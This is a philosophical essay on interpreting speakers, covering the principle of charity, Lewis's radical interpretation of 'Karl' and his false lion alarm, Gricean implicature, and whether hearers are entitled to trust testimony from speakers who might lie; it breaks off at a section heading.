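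Thagard and Nisbett also challenged Quine's claim that a translation must be at fault if it has people accepting contradictions. If an interpreter has already translated "and" and "not" successfully in many ordinary sentences, it may be more reasonable to conclude that a speaker is contradicting himself than to start the translation again. Their best example is the philosopher Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. He used everyday German words, and he meant to challenge the law of contradiction, which he thought motion violates. A translator who removed the contradiction would lose his point. Their example of the Nuer, a people studied by the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard, is weaker. The Nuer reportedly affirm that swamp light is spirit and deny that spirit is swamp light. This is a contradiction only if "is" means "is identical to". Otherwise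 it is as consistent as saying that whales are mammals but mammals are not whales.

Lee (2006) defends a form of charity that also places demands on psychologists. Before they conclude that subjects reason badly, they need evidence about how the subjects understood the experimenter's words, given what people normally expect in conversation. The aim is to describe people's reasoning accurately, and the subjects may still turn out to be muddled.

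*Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich 1985) describes some experiments whose results are hard to explain as misunderstandings. In one version of the selection task, only five of 128 university students chose the right cards. Some subjects then uncovered a card that broke the rule, agreed that it did, and still insisted they hadn't needed to look at it. In another experiment, people read a description of a man and judged it more likely that he was a Republican lawyer than that he was a lawyer, which is impossible. The experimenters put the two questions to different groups, so nobody saw a contrast that might have led them to take "lawyer" to mean a lawyer who wasn't a Republican. Context does make a difference in the selection task, though. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 subjects chose correctly.

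Stich used these results against the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing beliefs to something means treating it as thoroughly rational. On Dennett's view, we can't coherently describe someone as believing a contradiction. Stich replied that we have no trouble describing the students' mistaken beliefs about the cards. In his view, attributing beliefs presupposes that the agent is "in relevant ways, similar to ourselves". This explains why we can easily describe errors we can imagine making, and why a blatant contradiction makes us suspect the translation, since we can't imagine accepting one.

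Ludwig replies to the psychologists that an experimenter can identify errors only in someone who is mostly rational. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Stich could agree that the students are mostly rational and add that this is because they are like us. The two views differ on an agent that reasons well but has concerns that are very strange to us. Ludwig could count it as a believer because its attitudes are coherent, but on Stich's account we would struggle to say what it believes.

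The philosopher Alvin Goldman based his simulation theory of interpretation on the resemblance between people's minds. He held that we interpret people by imagining ourselves in their situation and seeing what we would then believe and decide. He found charity implausible as a description of how we interpret people, because we readily attribute false and even inconsistent beliefs to each other. People often fail to notice what follows from their beliefs, and may be psychologically incapable of noticing all of it. An interpreter who simulates others doesn't need a theory of such failures, because she will tend to miss the same things herself.

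If people simulated each other accurately, they would expect the mistakes that others really make. Saxe (2005), in *Against Simulation*, argues that observers' errors show they rely instead on a rough theory of how minds work. Observers tend to think others are more rational than they really are, and are also prone to "naive cynicism", expecting others to be more self-serving than they really are. These errors are evidence against simulation as a full account of what interpreters do. They don't undermine Grandy's advice about what interpreters should do, but they suggest it is hard to follow.

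### What charity is for

Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, replies that most of these critics have misdescribed the principle. As he understands Wilson's original version, it determines what a person's words mean given the sentences they hold true, but is not a method for finding out which sentences those are. Suppose a hiker meets a bear. We can use simulation to work out that he believes he is in danger and wants to get away, while charity helps determine what he means by the word "bear". Both accounts could be correct, so evidence that people simulate each other is not evidence against charity.

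Jackman also denies that the principle leads to silly readings like the one at Grandy's party. If a man regularly feels drips from air conditioners and says "It's raining", counting the drips as rain would make more of his statements true. But he is also committed to the claim that rain doesn't come from air conditioners, even if he has never said so. Jackman weights commitments by which ones the speaker would keep if he found that they conflicted. The man would sooner admit that it wasn't raining than insist that air conditioners produce rain, so the charitable reading doesn't count the drips as rain. Similarly, Paul would presumably give up his belief that the man in front of him is a philosopher before he gave up the idea that he was talking about that man.

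This version of the principle doesn't require most of a person's beliefs to be true. Suppose someone has fifteen beliefs about "Aristotle". If seven are true of one man and at most six are true of anyone else, then other things equal, the name refers to the first man, even though the other eight beliefs are false. Jackman treats rationality as a separate requirement from charity, whereas Davidson conflated the two.

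I think this is a good answer to Goldman, but it gives charity a narrower role. An interpreter can apply Jackman's principle only after she has worked out what the speaker holds true, and for that she still needs something like simulation or a theory of how people think. A lie is not one of the speaker's commitments. If she mistakes it for one, she will try to interpret him so that a sentence he thinks is false comes out true.

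### Predicting a lie

Grandy's interpreter can make better sense of the trapper because she asks both what she would think in his position and what she would say. If she had found a good place for rabbits and wanted to keep it to herself, she would know the rabbits were there but tell a stranger they weren't. She can therefore predict his false statement while crediting him with a true belief, which an interpreter who only tries to make his statements true cannot do.

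Predicting what someone will say depends on knowing what they want. Suppose Paul calls the man with the martini a philosopher, though he knows the man is a banker, because he wants a friend to embarrass herself by asking him about Kant. If we had that aim, we might say the same thing. The principle of humanity therefore makes both an honest mistake and a practical joke intelligible. The interpreter has to find out which it was from what Paul knew and wanted, and he can lie about those too if she asks him.

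A liar can also take advantage of an interpreter who expects understandable errors. An estate agent who tells a buyer that a damp house is dry can later say he must have misread the survey, a plausible excuse because people do misread surveys. The buyer's best evidence may be the pattern over many sales. Honest misreadings should sometimes make a house sound worse than it is, so if the agent's mistakes always help him sell, they are probably not all honest. This isn't conclusive, because wishful thinking could bias his beliefs in the same direction.

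Thagard and Nisbett warned of the opposite mistake, which is to assume that others reason perfectly and so put their disagreements with us down to self-interest or immorality. Suppose an inspector accuses a small hospital of falsifying its records because two thirds of the babies born there one day were boys. A statistician who assumes that everyone understands small samples will conclude that the inspector has a grudge against the hospital, but the inspector may only have made the same error as the subjects in the experiment. Saxe found that observers overrate both people's rationality and their selfishness, which fits this warning well but doesn't establish that one error causes the other.

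Using oneself as the model is also less reliable the more the agent differs from the interpreter. Even among people, someone who would never lie about rabbits will be slower to suspect the trapper than someone who has lied about them. The problem is much worse with a creature whose wants and fears we don't share, because we can't work out what it would gain from misleading us, or whether it would mind being caught, by imagining ourselves in its situation.

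Dennett thought that we could treat even creatures from another planet as rational if natural selection had shaped them. As Stich reconstructs the supporting argument, true beliefs help animals survive, so selection should favour ways of thinking that mostly produce them. Stich answered with experiments by the psychologist John Garcia, whose team gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After one episode the rats strongly avoided the flavour, and other laboratories found the same effect even when the radiation came twelve hours after the meal. If this reflects a belief that the food caused the illness, the belief was false. Stich suspects that it would usually be false in the wild too, where many illnesses don't come from food. Selection could still favour the habit, because a rat loses little by avoiding a harmless food and may die from eating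 a poisonous one.

The experimenters learned this by observing what the rats avoided afterwards, not by imagining what they would have concluded in the rat's place. The rats avoided the taste of the food, but not the size of the pellets or the cage where they had eaten. This method is close to what Thagard and Nisbett recommended, and it can work for an agent that is nothing like the interpreter. But it helped that the rats weren't trying to mislead anyone about what they had learned.

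## Reading behaviour before words

Garcia learned what his rats had concluded by watching what they ate. In *Radical interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) proposed interpreting people in a similar way, starting from their behaviour and treating speech as part of it. His paper shares its title with Davidson's essay of the year before and, as Stalnaker notes in *Lewis on Intentionality*, began as a response to Davidson. Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, so she must already have judged that he is sincere. Lewis made that judgment part of the problem, which meant asking what the speaker wants.

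### Everything about Karl except his mind

Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing yet about his mind. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what the particles in his body are doing, and how all this would have gone if things had been different. From these facts we have to work out:

- what Karl believes and wants, as we would put it in our language;
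- what he believes and wants, as he would put it in his own;
- what the sentences of his language mean.

Karl speaks pig Latin. We might discover that he believes snow is white without knowing that he would express this as "owsnay isyay itewhay", or discover that he accepts that sentence without knowing that it is about snow.

Lewis was asking how the physical facts about Karl determine what he believes, not proposing a way to find out what people think. He assumed that the physical facts determine the mental ones as far as anything does, so two physically identical Karls couldn't differ in what they believed, wanted or meant. He imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about Karl to dramatise this question. Nobody could know this much about another person. A real interpreter faces all the same problems and, as Lewis pointed out, has much less data, memory and intelligence.

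To get from the physical facts to the mental ones, Lewis relied on what he called our general theory of persons, our common-sense understanding of how people's experiences, beliefs, desires and actions normally fit together. He held that the words "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from this theory, so nothing in Karl counts as a belief unless it behaves more or less as the theory predicts.

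This gives charity a different basis from the ones Quine and Davidson offered. Quine thought that bad translation was more likely than great silliness in the speaker, and Davidson argued from the public nature of language. For Lewis, charity is part of our ordinary idea of a believer. He kept scientific discoveries out of the theory because adding them would change what the theory was about. On his view, an interpreter could still learn from psychology how people reason, as Thagard and Nisbett would have her do, but she wouldn't learn from it what a belief is.

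### Six constraints

Lewis drew six principles from this common-sense theory, while admitting that some might be redundant and that he might have missed others:

- Charity: Karl believes what he ought to believe and wants what he ought to want.
- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they should make raising it a good idea.
- Truthfulness: Karl and the people he talks to share a convention of truthfulness. They try to utter the sentences of their language only when those sentences are true, and they expect each other to do the same.
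- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of all Karl's sentences, as Ludwig's four rules did for "Jean aime Marie".
- Manifestation: the sentences Karl could be brought to utter are normally ones he believes.
- The triangle principle: Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whichever language we state them in. If "ownsnay isyay itewhay" means that snow is white, he believes that sentence exactly as strongly as he believes that snow is white.

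What Karl ought to believe is a matter of opinion, and Lewis said we have to use our own, since the alternative is to use one we don't hold. But he didn't think Karl had to agree with us. His improved version of charity requires that some single way of learning from evidence would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. If Karl has seen only white swans, he may well believe that all swans are white, as we would have if we had never seen a black one.

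Lewis treated desires in the same way. Some shared set of basic values should produce roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. The word "roughly" allows for differences in upbringing, since Karl may have learned to distrust hasty generalisations or to like raw eel. This closely resembles Grandy's principle of humanity, but Lewis relies on a shared way of learning where Grandy's interpreter relies on imagination.

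Charity and rationalization, on Lewis's list, don't mention sincerity at all. He left that to truthfulness and manifestation.

He spelled out the convention of truthfulness for the word "Ionlay!", which is pig Latin for "lion". If "Ionlay!" is true when a lion is present, then Karl should have these attitudes:

1. He wants not to utter "Ionlay!" unless a lion is present.
2. He believes that the people he talks to want the same.
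3. When he hears "Ionlay!", he believes that a lion is present.
4. He believes that the others respond to it in the same way.
5. He believes that they expect all this of him, or at least don't expect anything contrary to it.
6. He believes that they also expect him to have the belief just described, or at least don't expect otherwise.

The list could continue with further expectations about expectations. Sincerity here consists of what Karl and his neighbours want and expect, which an interpreter can look for in their behaviour. Because desires come in degrees in Lewis's account, Karl can really want to be truthful and still lie when he wants something else more.

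### The exception for deception

Under the manifestation principle, we should be able to read Karl's beliefs off what he is disposed to say, unless he has "some special reason for deception or secrecy". So the interpreter has to know something about what Karl is after before she can count a remark as evidence of what he believes, and so does Davidson's interpreter. If Karl is hungry and sitting next to food that he would have to share, his shout of "Ionlay!" is weaker evidence than the same shout from a man on a hilltop with nothing to gain.

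The condition also excludes some true remarks, because people often have a motive to say something true. If a real lion approaches while Karl is eating with his neighbours, a shout of "Ionlay!" will save their lives and also clear them away from the food. An interpreter who ignores every remark that serves the speaker's interests will ignore this one. That does little harm if she has plenty of other remarks to go on, but she would have none left if Karl had a reason to keep secrets from everyone about everything.

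### A false alarm at dinner

Suppose Karl and his neighbours are sitting round a roast antelope, with no lion for miles. Karl looks towards the long grass and shouts "Ionlay!" The others run away, and he stays and eats the antelope. On earlier occasions, when someone shouted "Ionlay!" and there was a lion, Karl ran with everyone else.

Lewis described two main ways of interpreting someone like Karl. He built the first, Method 1, from Davidson's essays. Applied to the antelope dinner, its five steps might go like this:

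1. The interpreter guesses Karl's beliefs and desires by charity. He has seen no sign of a lion, so she supposes he believes there isn't one. She would be happy to share the meal herself, so she supposes that he is too.
2. She sets aside any remarks that Karl seems to have a reason to make deceptively, and takes the rest to show which sentences he believes. Since she thinks he is content to share, she sees no reason for a trick, and records that he believes "Ionlay!"
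3. She now works out meanings and revises his beliefs together, balancing charity against the need for simple rules of grammar. "Ionlay!" usually goes with lions, so she takes it to mean that a lion is present. She concludes that Karl wrongly thought there was one.
4. She revises his desires to make sense of everything he does. Karl has always run from lions, but this time he sat and ate while, as she thinks, he believed one was near. She decides that he must have been hungry enough to risk his life.
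5. She checks whether this new picture would have changed her decision about which remarks to set aside. It would, because a man that hungry has an excellent reason to frighten everyone else away. She goes back to the second step, sets the shout aside, and concludes on the next round that Karl never believed there was a lion.

The interpreter corrects herself here only because of how she explained Karl's staying put. She might have decided instead that he had lost his fear of lions that week. He would then have had no obvious reason to deceive anyone, and she would have settled on a stable picture of him as a brave man who had made a mistake. Lewis said we could hope to reach a stable solution if the choice of remarks to set aside didn't depend too heavily on the details of Karl's beliefs and desires. When Karl is lying, the choice does depend heavily on them, and a stable solution may be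 wrong.

Method 2 goes in nearly the opposite order. The interpreter first works out all of Karl's beliefs and desires from his evidence and behaviour, using charity and rationalization. She treats his speech as more behaviour that needs a reason, and doesn't yet assign a meaning to utterances such as "Ionlay!"

She can get quite far by asking why he stayed. Lewis wanted to state rationalization in terms of decision theory, on which a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of its possible outcomes' values to him, weighted by how likely he thinks they are. Suppose eating undisturbed is worth 10 to Karl, running away is worth 0, and being caught by a lion is worth −1,000. Suppose also that if he stays while a lion is near, it will catch him. If *p* is the degree to which he believes that a lion is near, then the expected utility of staying is

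10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*.

This is greater than 0 only if *p* is less than 10/1,010, which is about 1 per cent. So if Karl has an ordinary fear of lions and he stays, he must be almost certain that there isn't one. But if the value to him of being caught were only −10, he would stay whenever *p* was below one half. The interpreter therefore can't tell what he believes from the fact that he stays unless she also knows how much he fears being caught. To rule out the possibility that he fears it very little, she needs to know that he has fled from lions before, and to assume that his basic values are like ours.

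She also has to explain the shout. Karl has often seen people run when they hear that noise. She can therefore suppose that he wanted the antelope to himself and expected the noise to drive the others off, much as a farmer expects clapping to drive off crows.

She turns to meanings only after this, looking for truth conditions that would make Karl and his neighbours parties to a convention of truthfulness. "A lion is present" fits well, since they mostly shout "Ionlay!" when there is a lion and run when they hear it. Karl's trick fits too, because it relies on the others taking the shout to mean that a lion has come, and he expects them to. His shout goes against only one of the six attitudes on Lewis's list, the desire not to say "Ionlay!" when there is no lion, and he may have that desire but be too hungry to act on it.

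Finally, the interpreter uses the triangle principle to restate Karl's beliefs in Karl's language. He is almost certain that there is no lion, and "Ionlay!" means that there is one, so he must almost entirely disbelieve what he shouted. She has discovered that he said something he believes false, without having to decide beforehand whether to trust him. Lewis thought that the manifestation principle would then be satisfied automatically, because it follows from the other principles.

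This doesn't quite establish that Karl meant to deceive anyone. Perhaps on this occasion he thinks of "Ionlay!" as the farmer thinks of clapping, as a noise that gets results, without considering what his neighbours will believe. More of his behaviour could help settle this. If he only tries the trick where long grass blocks the view, and points into the grass as he shouts, he is probably thinking about what the others can check.

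### Why Lewis started with conduct

Lewis's two main complaints about Method 1 were that it makes no use of the principle of truthfulness and that it uses rationalization to adjust Karl's desires but not his beliefs. The antelope dinner illustrates the second fault. The interpreter took Karl at his word and credited him with believing in a lion, and when his behaviour didn't fit, she revised her account of what he wanted. In Method 2, his behaviour counts from the start as evidence that he doesn't hold the belief.

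Lewis thought both faults came from relying too much on speech to show belief. People also show what they believe by what they do, and language is a practice they share with others. He suspected that Davidson's problem of getting from the sentences Karl believes to their meanings might have many equally good answers on its own, even if the whole problem had only one.

But Method 2 requires the interpreter to learn a great deal from conduct alone. Karl's behaviour is richer than that of Davidson's barking dog, but the convention of truthfulness requires him to have beliefs about what his neighbours expect him to believe about their expectations. It is hard to see how he could show that he had such beliefs without talking. Lewis said only that he hoped the interpreter could work out attitudes first and meanings afterwards without losing any definite answers. If she couldn't, she could use Method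 3, which is to try complete interpretations until one satisfies all six principles as well as possible. He didn't consider this much of a setback, because his imaginary interpreter has unlimited patience.

Davidson published a reply in the same issue of *Synthese*. The *Bibliography of Davidson's Publications* lists it as an appendix to "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" in the 2001 edition of his essays. In "Communication and Convention", he challenged the idea of convention on which Lewis's principle of truthfulness rests. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a recurring coordination problem. In language, the problem is getting speakers and hearers to pair sounds with meanings in the same way. Bennett reports that Davidson regarded regularity as the weak point of this account.

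Davidson's doubt has some merit, because we can understand a slip of the tongue that nobody has made before. Still, a successful lie like Karl's seems to need some regularity in how people use words. His neighbours ran without looking because they had heard "Ionlay!" many times when there was a lion. If everyone had used the word as they pleased, the neighbours would have turned to see what he was shouting about.

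### Karl and others of his kind

In a postscript to the paper, published in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) said that he had put his question too individualistically. His example was a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain state of its hardware counts as having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. Suppose the same state does something else in a defective one. If we had only that calculator, we would have no reason to say that the number was in the register. But we go by how the model generally works, so we say that the number is there in the defective one too.

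Lewis thought the same could be true of Karl. Someone studying him alone might find no reason to think that he believes himself a fool or wants to be famous. He could still have those attitudes if he is in the states that amount to them in other people. The interpreter should therefore choose the general scheme for assigning beliefs and desires to physical states that works best for the actual and possible behaviour of Karl's whole kind. Karl has whatever beliefs that scheme assigns to him, even if they fit his own behaviour badly.

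This allows for a kind of deceiver that the 1974 version would have had trouble with. Suppose Karl has pretended since childhood to worship a river god, and is now so practised that he would keep up the pretence in any situation he could ever meet. Considered alone, he is best interpreted as a believer. But if he is in the state that leads his neighbours to walk past the shrine with a shrug, then on Lewis's revised view he doesn't believe in the god, even though nobody could tell this by watching him.

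Lewis held that people like this must be rare exceptions. If the state hardly ever led anyone to ignore the shrine, we would have no grounds for calling it disbelief. Whether a population could lie more often than not is a separate question, since liars can have beliefs that work normally. The comparison also requires other agents of the same kind. Lewis said that if Karl were unique, his original question would have been the right one. He also allowed that people might turn out to differ so much physically that Karl's kind contained nobody else.

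### Readings that Elliott rejects

Elliott (2023) says in *Radical Misinterpretation* that much of the later discussion treats Lewis's theory as simpler than it was, and puts much of the blame on the 1974 paper. Lewis later advised readers to be careful with that paper. He wrote that it had begun as a conversation with Davidson and that he "went rather too far in granting undisputed common ground".

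Many readers think Lewis accepted interpretationism, the view that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Elliott replies that Lewis thought beliefs and desires were real inner states that cause behaviour. On this reading, we identify those states by what they normally do in members of the agent's kind, so the man at the river shrine can be a disbeliever.

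Another common reading treats charity and rationalization as separate criteria. Anandi Hattiangadi compares them to voters ranking interpretations. One voter ranks them by how well Karl's beliefs fit his evidence, another by how well his attitudes explain his behaviour, and a third, added in her model, by how natural and ungerrymandered the contents of his beliefs and desires are. The right interpretation is the best compromise. Elliott objects that none of these rankings depends on what Karl would have done if his evidence had been different. Yet a man who never meets a clown can still be afraid of clowns, because he would run if he met one.

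Lewis's later work took account of this. In Elliott's simplified reconstruction, *P* gives Karl's degrees of belief and *U* gives the value he places on each way the world might be. If he receives some evidence *e*, his new degrees of belief should be *P*( · | *e*), his old ones adjusted on the assumption that *e* is true. The interpretation fits only if, for every *e* he might receive, he would then act to maximise expected utility by those new beliefs and the same values. This rules out the brave man who made a mistake at the antelope dinner. He and the liar would both shout and then sit and eat, but if a lion really walked out of the grass, the liar would run and the brave man would go on eating.

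More than one interpretation can fit a person's behaviour, so Lewis added what he came to call principles of humanity. These favour beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who had lived that person's life. For instance, we shouldn't suppose that someone has a basic craving for a saucer of mud.

Elliott also rejects the idea that Lewis wanted the interpreter to make Karl as rational as possible. Common sense credits people with only "a modicum of rationality", and Lewis thought a good interpretation should do the same. Suppose Karl shouts "Ionlay!" at a yellow bush, realises his mistake as the others disappear, then shrugs and starts eating. He would look cleverer if he had shouted on purpose to drive the others away, but people often make such mistakes, and an interpreter who always preferred the cleverer explanation would mistake many of them for deception.

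Some critics argue that Lewis's theory is circular, because it uses facts about what Karl sees and which options he is choosing between, and these are partly facts about his mind. Elliott answers that Lewis never asked the interpreter to establish these facts first. The interpreter works out Karl's experiences, beliefs, desires and options together, from how his surroundings affect him and how he behaves. For example, a state that round objects usually cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, but only if it also leads to the beliefs and actions we would expect from someone who had seen something round.

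Elliott also denies that Lewis meant to read Karl's preferences off his choices and then calculate his beliefs and desires from those preferences. In Elliott's example, Karl is cycling towards someone riding in his lane. He would most like to change lanes, would next prefer to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and would least like to stop. If he found out that he couldn't change lanes, though, he might suspect that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop rather than carry on. Taking an option away also gives a person new information. Testing Karl's honesty by stopping him from shouting at the next dinner would raise the same difficulty, because Karl would then know that someone suspected him.

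### When the interpreter sees only part of it

A liar could hardly mislead Lewis's imaginary interpreter, because she knows what Karl would do if nobody were watching and what state his brain is in, and he can't hide either from her. His neighbours know only what they see. If Karl runs fifty paces with them before doubling back behind some rocks, those who keep running have good evidence that he believed in the lion. They can still follow Lewis's advice and treat the shout as something Karl did, by asking what he got out of it. But he can stage his conduct as well as his words when he knows that others are watching, so what he does when he believes he is alone is better evidence, though harder for them to get.

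The neighbours may also find that two accounts fit everything they know. Perhaps Karl planned the whole thing, or perhaps he mistook a yellow bush for an antelope, ran in earnest, noticed his mistake and came back for his dinner. Lewis was confident that no such tie would remain once all the facts were in. If someone proved that two quite different interpretations of Karl satisfied every principle perfectly, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the principles. His confidence didn't extend to the neighbours, who have only some of the facts and might have to wait for the next antelope to learn which account is right.

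## The case for believing what people say

When Karl's neighbours hear "Ionlay!" they have to run or stay, so they can't wait for the next antelope before deciding whether to believe it. Other hearers are often in the same position. They understand what someone has said but can't check it, and they usually believe it. Philosophers use the word testimony for any statement considered as a source of belief for the hearer, whether it comes from a witness in court or a stranger giving directions. They mostly agree that people learn a great deal from testimony, but disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe it when the speaker might be lying.

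### What speakers mean beyond what they say

Hearers usually learn more from a remark than its words state. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained this with what he called the cooperative principle: speakers should contribute whatever the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes the more specific rules, or maxims, that he placed under it:

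- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true, and so avoid saying what you believe false or have too little evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear.

In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is low on petrol, and someone answers that there is a station round the corner. She hasn't said the station is open, but her answer would be no use if she thought it was shut, so he infers that she thinks it is open. Grice called an unstated message of this kind a conversational implicature.

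The same reasoning can lead a hearer astray. Suppose a technician has wiped a client's entire archive by mistake. His manager asks what happened to it, and he answers, "Some of the files were deleted." This is true, because if all the files are gone then some of them are. The manager nevertheless concludes that others survive. Spelled out, her reasoning goes like this:

1. He said that some of the files were deleted.
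2. He is cooperating, since she has no reason to think otherwise.
3. If he believed that all the files were gone, a cooperative answer would have been "all", which is more informative and just as short.
4. He has looked at the archive, so he knows whether any files are left.
5. So he must believe that some files are left.
6. He knows she can work this out and has done nothing to stop her, so he must want her to think it.

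Her mistake is at the second step. Like Mary when she answered the question about Valentino, the technician believes what he said but has withheld information that he knows his hearer needs. He has also protected himself, because if the manager complains later, he can point out that he never said any files were left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), a speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what he asserts, but arguably takes less responsibility for what he only implies.

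Working out what someone means is still a separate step from believing it. A manager who distrusted the technician could use the same reasoning to work out what he wanted her to think, then check the archive herself.

### Reid, Hume and the shortage of checks

*Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) begins with a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane, Washington, and that the weather there is nothing like Seattle's. Her hearer has no evidence either way about whether she is trustworthy. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, would have said that the hearer may believe her anyway, while David Hume would have said that the hearer first needs some reason to think such people tend to be right.

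In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Reid argued that people are born with two tendencies that suit each other. The principle of veracity is a tendency to speak the truth and say what we really think. The principle of credulity is a tendency to trust others to be truthful and believe what they tell us. Reid thought that people tell the truth without any inducement, and that even the worst people lie only when something tempts them.

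Reid's main evidence that credulity is innate was that children have so much of it. If people learned to trust others through reasoning and experience, their trust should grow with experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* quotes him as saying that it is instead "strongest in childhood, and limited and restrained by experience". Reid compared this early trust to the way adults carry children before they can walk. A child who refused to believe anything until she had tested it could never be taught.

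Hume held that we trust testimony only because we have observed that people's reports usually match the facts. On this view, the hearer in Graham's example reasons that people like the stranger have generally been right about things like where they grew up, so the stranger is probably right too.

The usual objection is that nobody has made nearly enough observations. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who also argued that reports in any language must be mostly true, pointed out that many of us have never seen a baby born, examined the circulation of the blood, or made the observations that show the stars to be immensely distant (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Many of the checks we do make also rely on testimony. If the hearer checks the stranger's claim about Spokane on a map, he is trusting the mapmaker. Reid thought that if people needed reasons to believe, most could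 not find them for "the thousandth part of what is told them".

Faulkner (2002), in *On the Rationality of Our Response to Testimony*, replies that we have far more reasons than this suggests, though we rarely spell them out. We distinguish between kinds of speaker and kinds of topic, and believe a stranger about the football scores more readily than about his own exploits. Faulkner's example is a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis without deliberating. The patient would stop believing the diagnosis if he found out that the doctor had invented his qualifications, which shows that the patient had been relying on those qualifications. Hearers are also warier of someone who contradicts himself or seems "worryingly eager to be believed", and readier to accept a statement that puts the speaker in a bad light.

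This is a convincing description of how adults respond to testimony, but it doesn't do what Hume wanted. The patient's belief that doctors know about medicine rests largely on what other people have told him. Graham argues in *What's Wrong With Testimony?* that if our reasons for trusting people come partly from earlier testimony, we still have to explain why we were justified in believing it, and default trust is a natural explanation. Faulkner argues that hearers have reasons for believing what they are told and that these can be good evidence, but he leaves open whether they are what justifies the belief.

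Graham adds that even if a hearer had personally checked enough testimony, this would not refute Reid, because a belief can have more than one source of support. For example, someone can feel a headache and also see himself grimacing in the mirror.

Past checks have a further weakness when the speaker may be deceptive. The Stanford Encyclopedia's examples of testimony that we ordinarily accept include the time, the weather and driving directions. Speakers have little or no motive to deceive about these subjects, and statements about them are among the easiest to check. The statements a hearer has confirmed will therefore mostly concern subjects that few people would bother to lie about, and they give an interpreter little reason to believe the rabbit trapper about the stream.

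### Burge's route from understanding to truth

Reid defended trust as part of human nature, while the American philosopher Tyler Burge tried to derive it from the nature of reason, which would extend it to speakers of any kind. In "Content Preservation" (1993) he proposed the Acceptance Principle: a person is entitled to accept something that she understands and that someone presents as true, "unless there are stronger reasons not to". She doesn't need an argument for the speaker's honesty, or even the ability to give one.

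Burge meant this as a starting point. He remarked, admittedly with some exaggeration, that it might never be the last word for anyone over the age of eleven. He also excluded implicatures, so the principle entitles the manager to believe that some of the files were deleted, but not that others survive.

As Graham reconstructs it, Burge's argument has three steps:

1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source. To produce statements with content, a being must have beliefs and intentions, interact with the world, and use reasons.
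2. A rational source is a sign of truth. Something counts as a reason for a belief only if it supports the belief's truth, and a rational being uses perception, memory and inference to form beliefs and correct mistakes.
3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth, and a hearer may accept it if nothing counts against it.

The argument allows for exceptions at every step. A parrot may produce an intelligible sentence, and a rational person may be wrong. The argument also doesn't depend on facts about human beings. Graham notes that it would apply equally to a Martian or "an intelligent blob".

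Much of the second step resembles the principle of charity, but the conclusion is about what the speaker says. Graham admits that for a long time he could not see how Burge got from true beliefs to true statements. He accepted that rational beings have many true beliefs, but not that this gives them any reason to share those beliefs.

### Whether it is rational to lie

Burge raised this problem himself. He agreed that lying can be rational in the sense that it serves the liar's interests. But he held that reason also has the function of presenting the truth regardless of anyone's interests, and that lying creates a conflict between this function and the pursuit of one's own ends. A liar may be making the best choice open to him, but he is not fully rational in one respect. Hearers may presume that a rational speaker isn't lying unless they have a special reason to suspect it.

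He supported this by considering what happens when people's interests conflict with the evidence. In one of Graham's examples, two scientists are competing for a prize, and the result of an experiment will decide which of them wins it. Both have the same reason to believe the result, whichever of them it favors. In another, a woman ignores strong evidence that her husband is having an affair because believing it would ruin her life. She may be better off, but her reasoning is still faulty.

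Graham agrees with Burge that we may believe people by default, but doubts that the nature of reason explains why. Even if reason has the function of conveying truth, it might not do so reliably. Camouflage has the function of hiding animals from predators, though most camouflaged animals may still get eaten, and a rabbit's alarm system has the function of detecting danger, though most of its alarms may be false. Burge himself came to accept that perception need not be reliable even in normal conditions. People often report what they have seen, so a rational, honest speaker could still be wrong much of the time.

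Graham's most serious objection is about honesty. He distinguishes reason's function of giving the truth to the reasoner from a supposed further function of passing that truth on to others. Burge's examples support only the first. The two scientists have the same reason to believe the result, but it doesn't follow that the one who sees it first has a reason to tell the other.

Telling someone something is also an action, and we judge actions differently from beliefs. Graham borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Owens. A man who believes something against the evidence because it suits him is irrational in one way, even if he benefits, but a woman who naps because she would rather rest than walk in the park isn't irrational at all. Someone who weighs the reasons for and against telling the truth and decides to lie seems more like the woman. Graham considers the reply that assertions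 express beliefs, so whatever governs beliefs should govern assertions too. He answers that an assertion is still something a person chooses to do.

This objection is hard to answer. To lie well, the trapper has to know where the rabbits are, predict what the interpreter will believe, and remember what he has told her. His reasoning is sound, and the better it is, the more convincing his lie is likely to be.

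One way to defend Burge is to deny that lying is ever rational. Batoon takes this approach in *Unified Agency, Rational Lies, and the Murderers at the Door* and traces it to Immanuel Kant's prohibition on lying, which Kant notoriously applied even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. But even if Batoon is right, hearers need to know how often speakers meet this standard. An intelligible sentence shows that its speaker is rational enough to talk, but plenty of people who are that rational still lie, so a hearer can't infer from the sentence alone that its speaker is too rational to lie.

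Graham prefers to explain people's honesty by facts about their social lives. In *What's Wrong With Testimony?* he suggests that people tell the truth to their children and relatives because they care about them, and to collaborators because they share a goal. They also want a good reputation, and others pressure them to be truthful. If this is right, hearers have good grounds for trusting most of the people they deal with. But those grounds weaken when a speaker has no ties to the hearer and no reputation to lose, however rational the speaker is.

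### Fricker's watchful hearer

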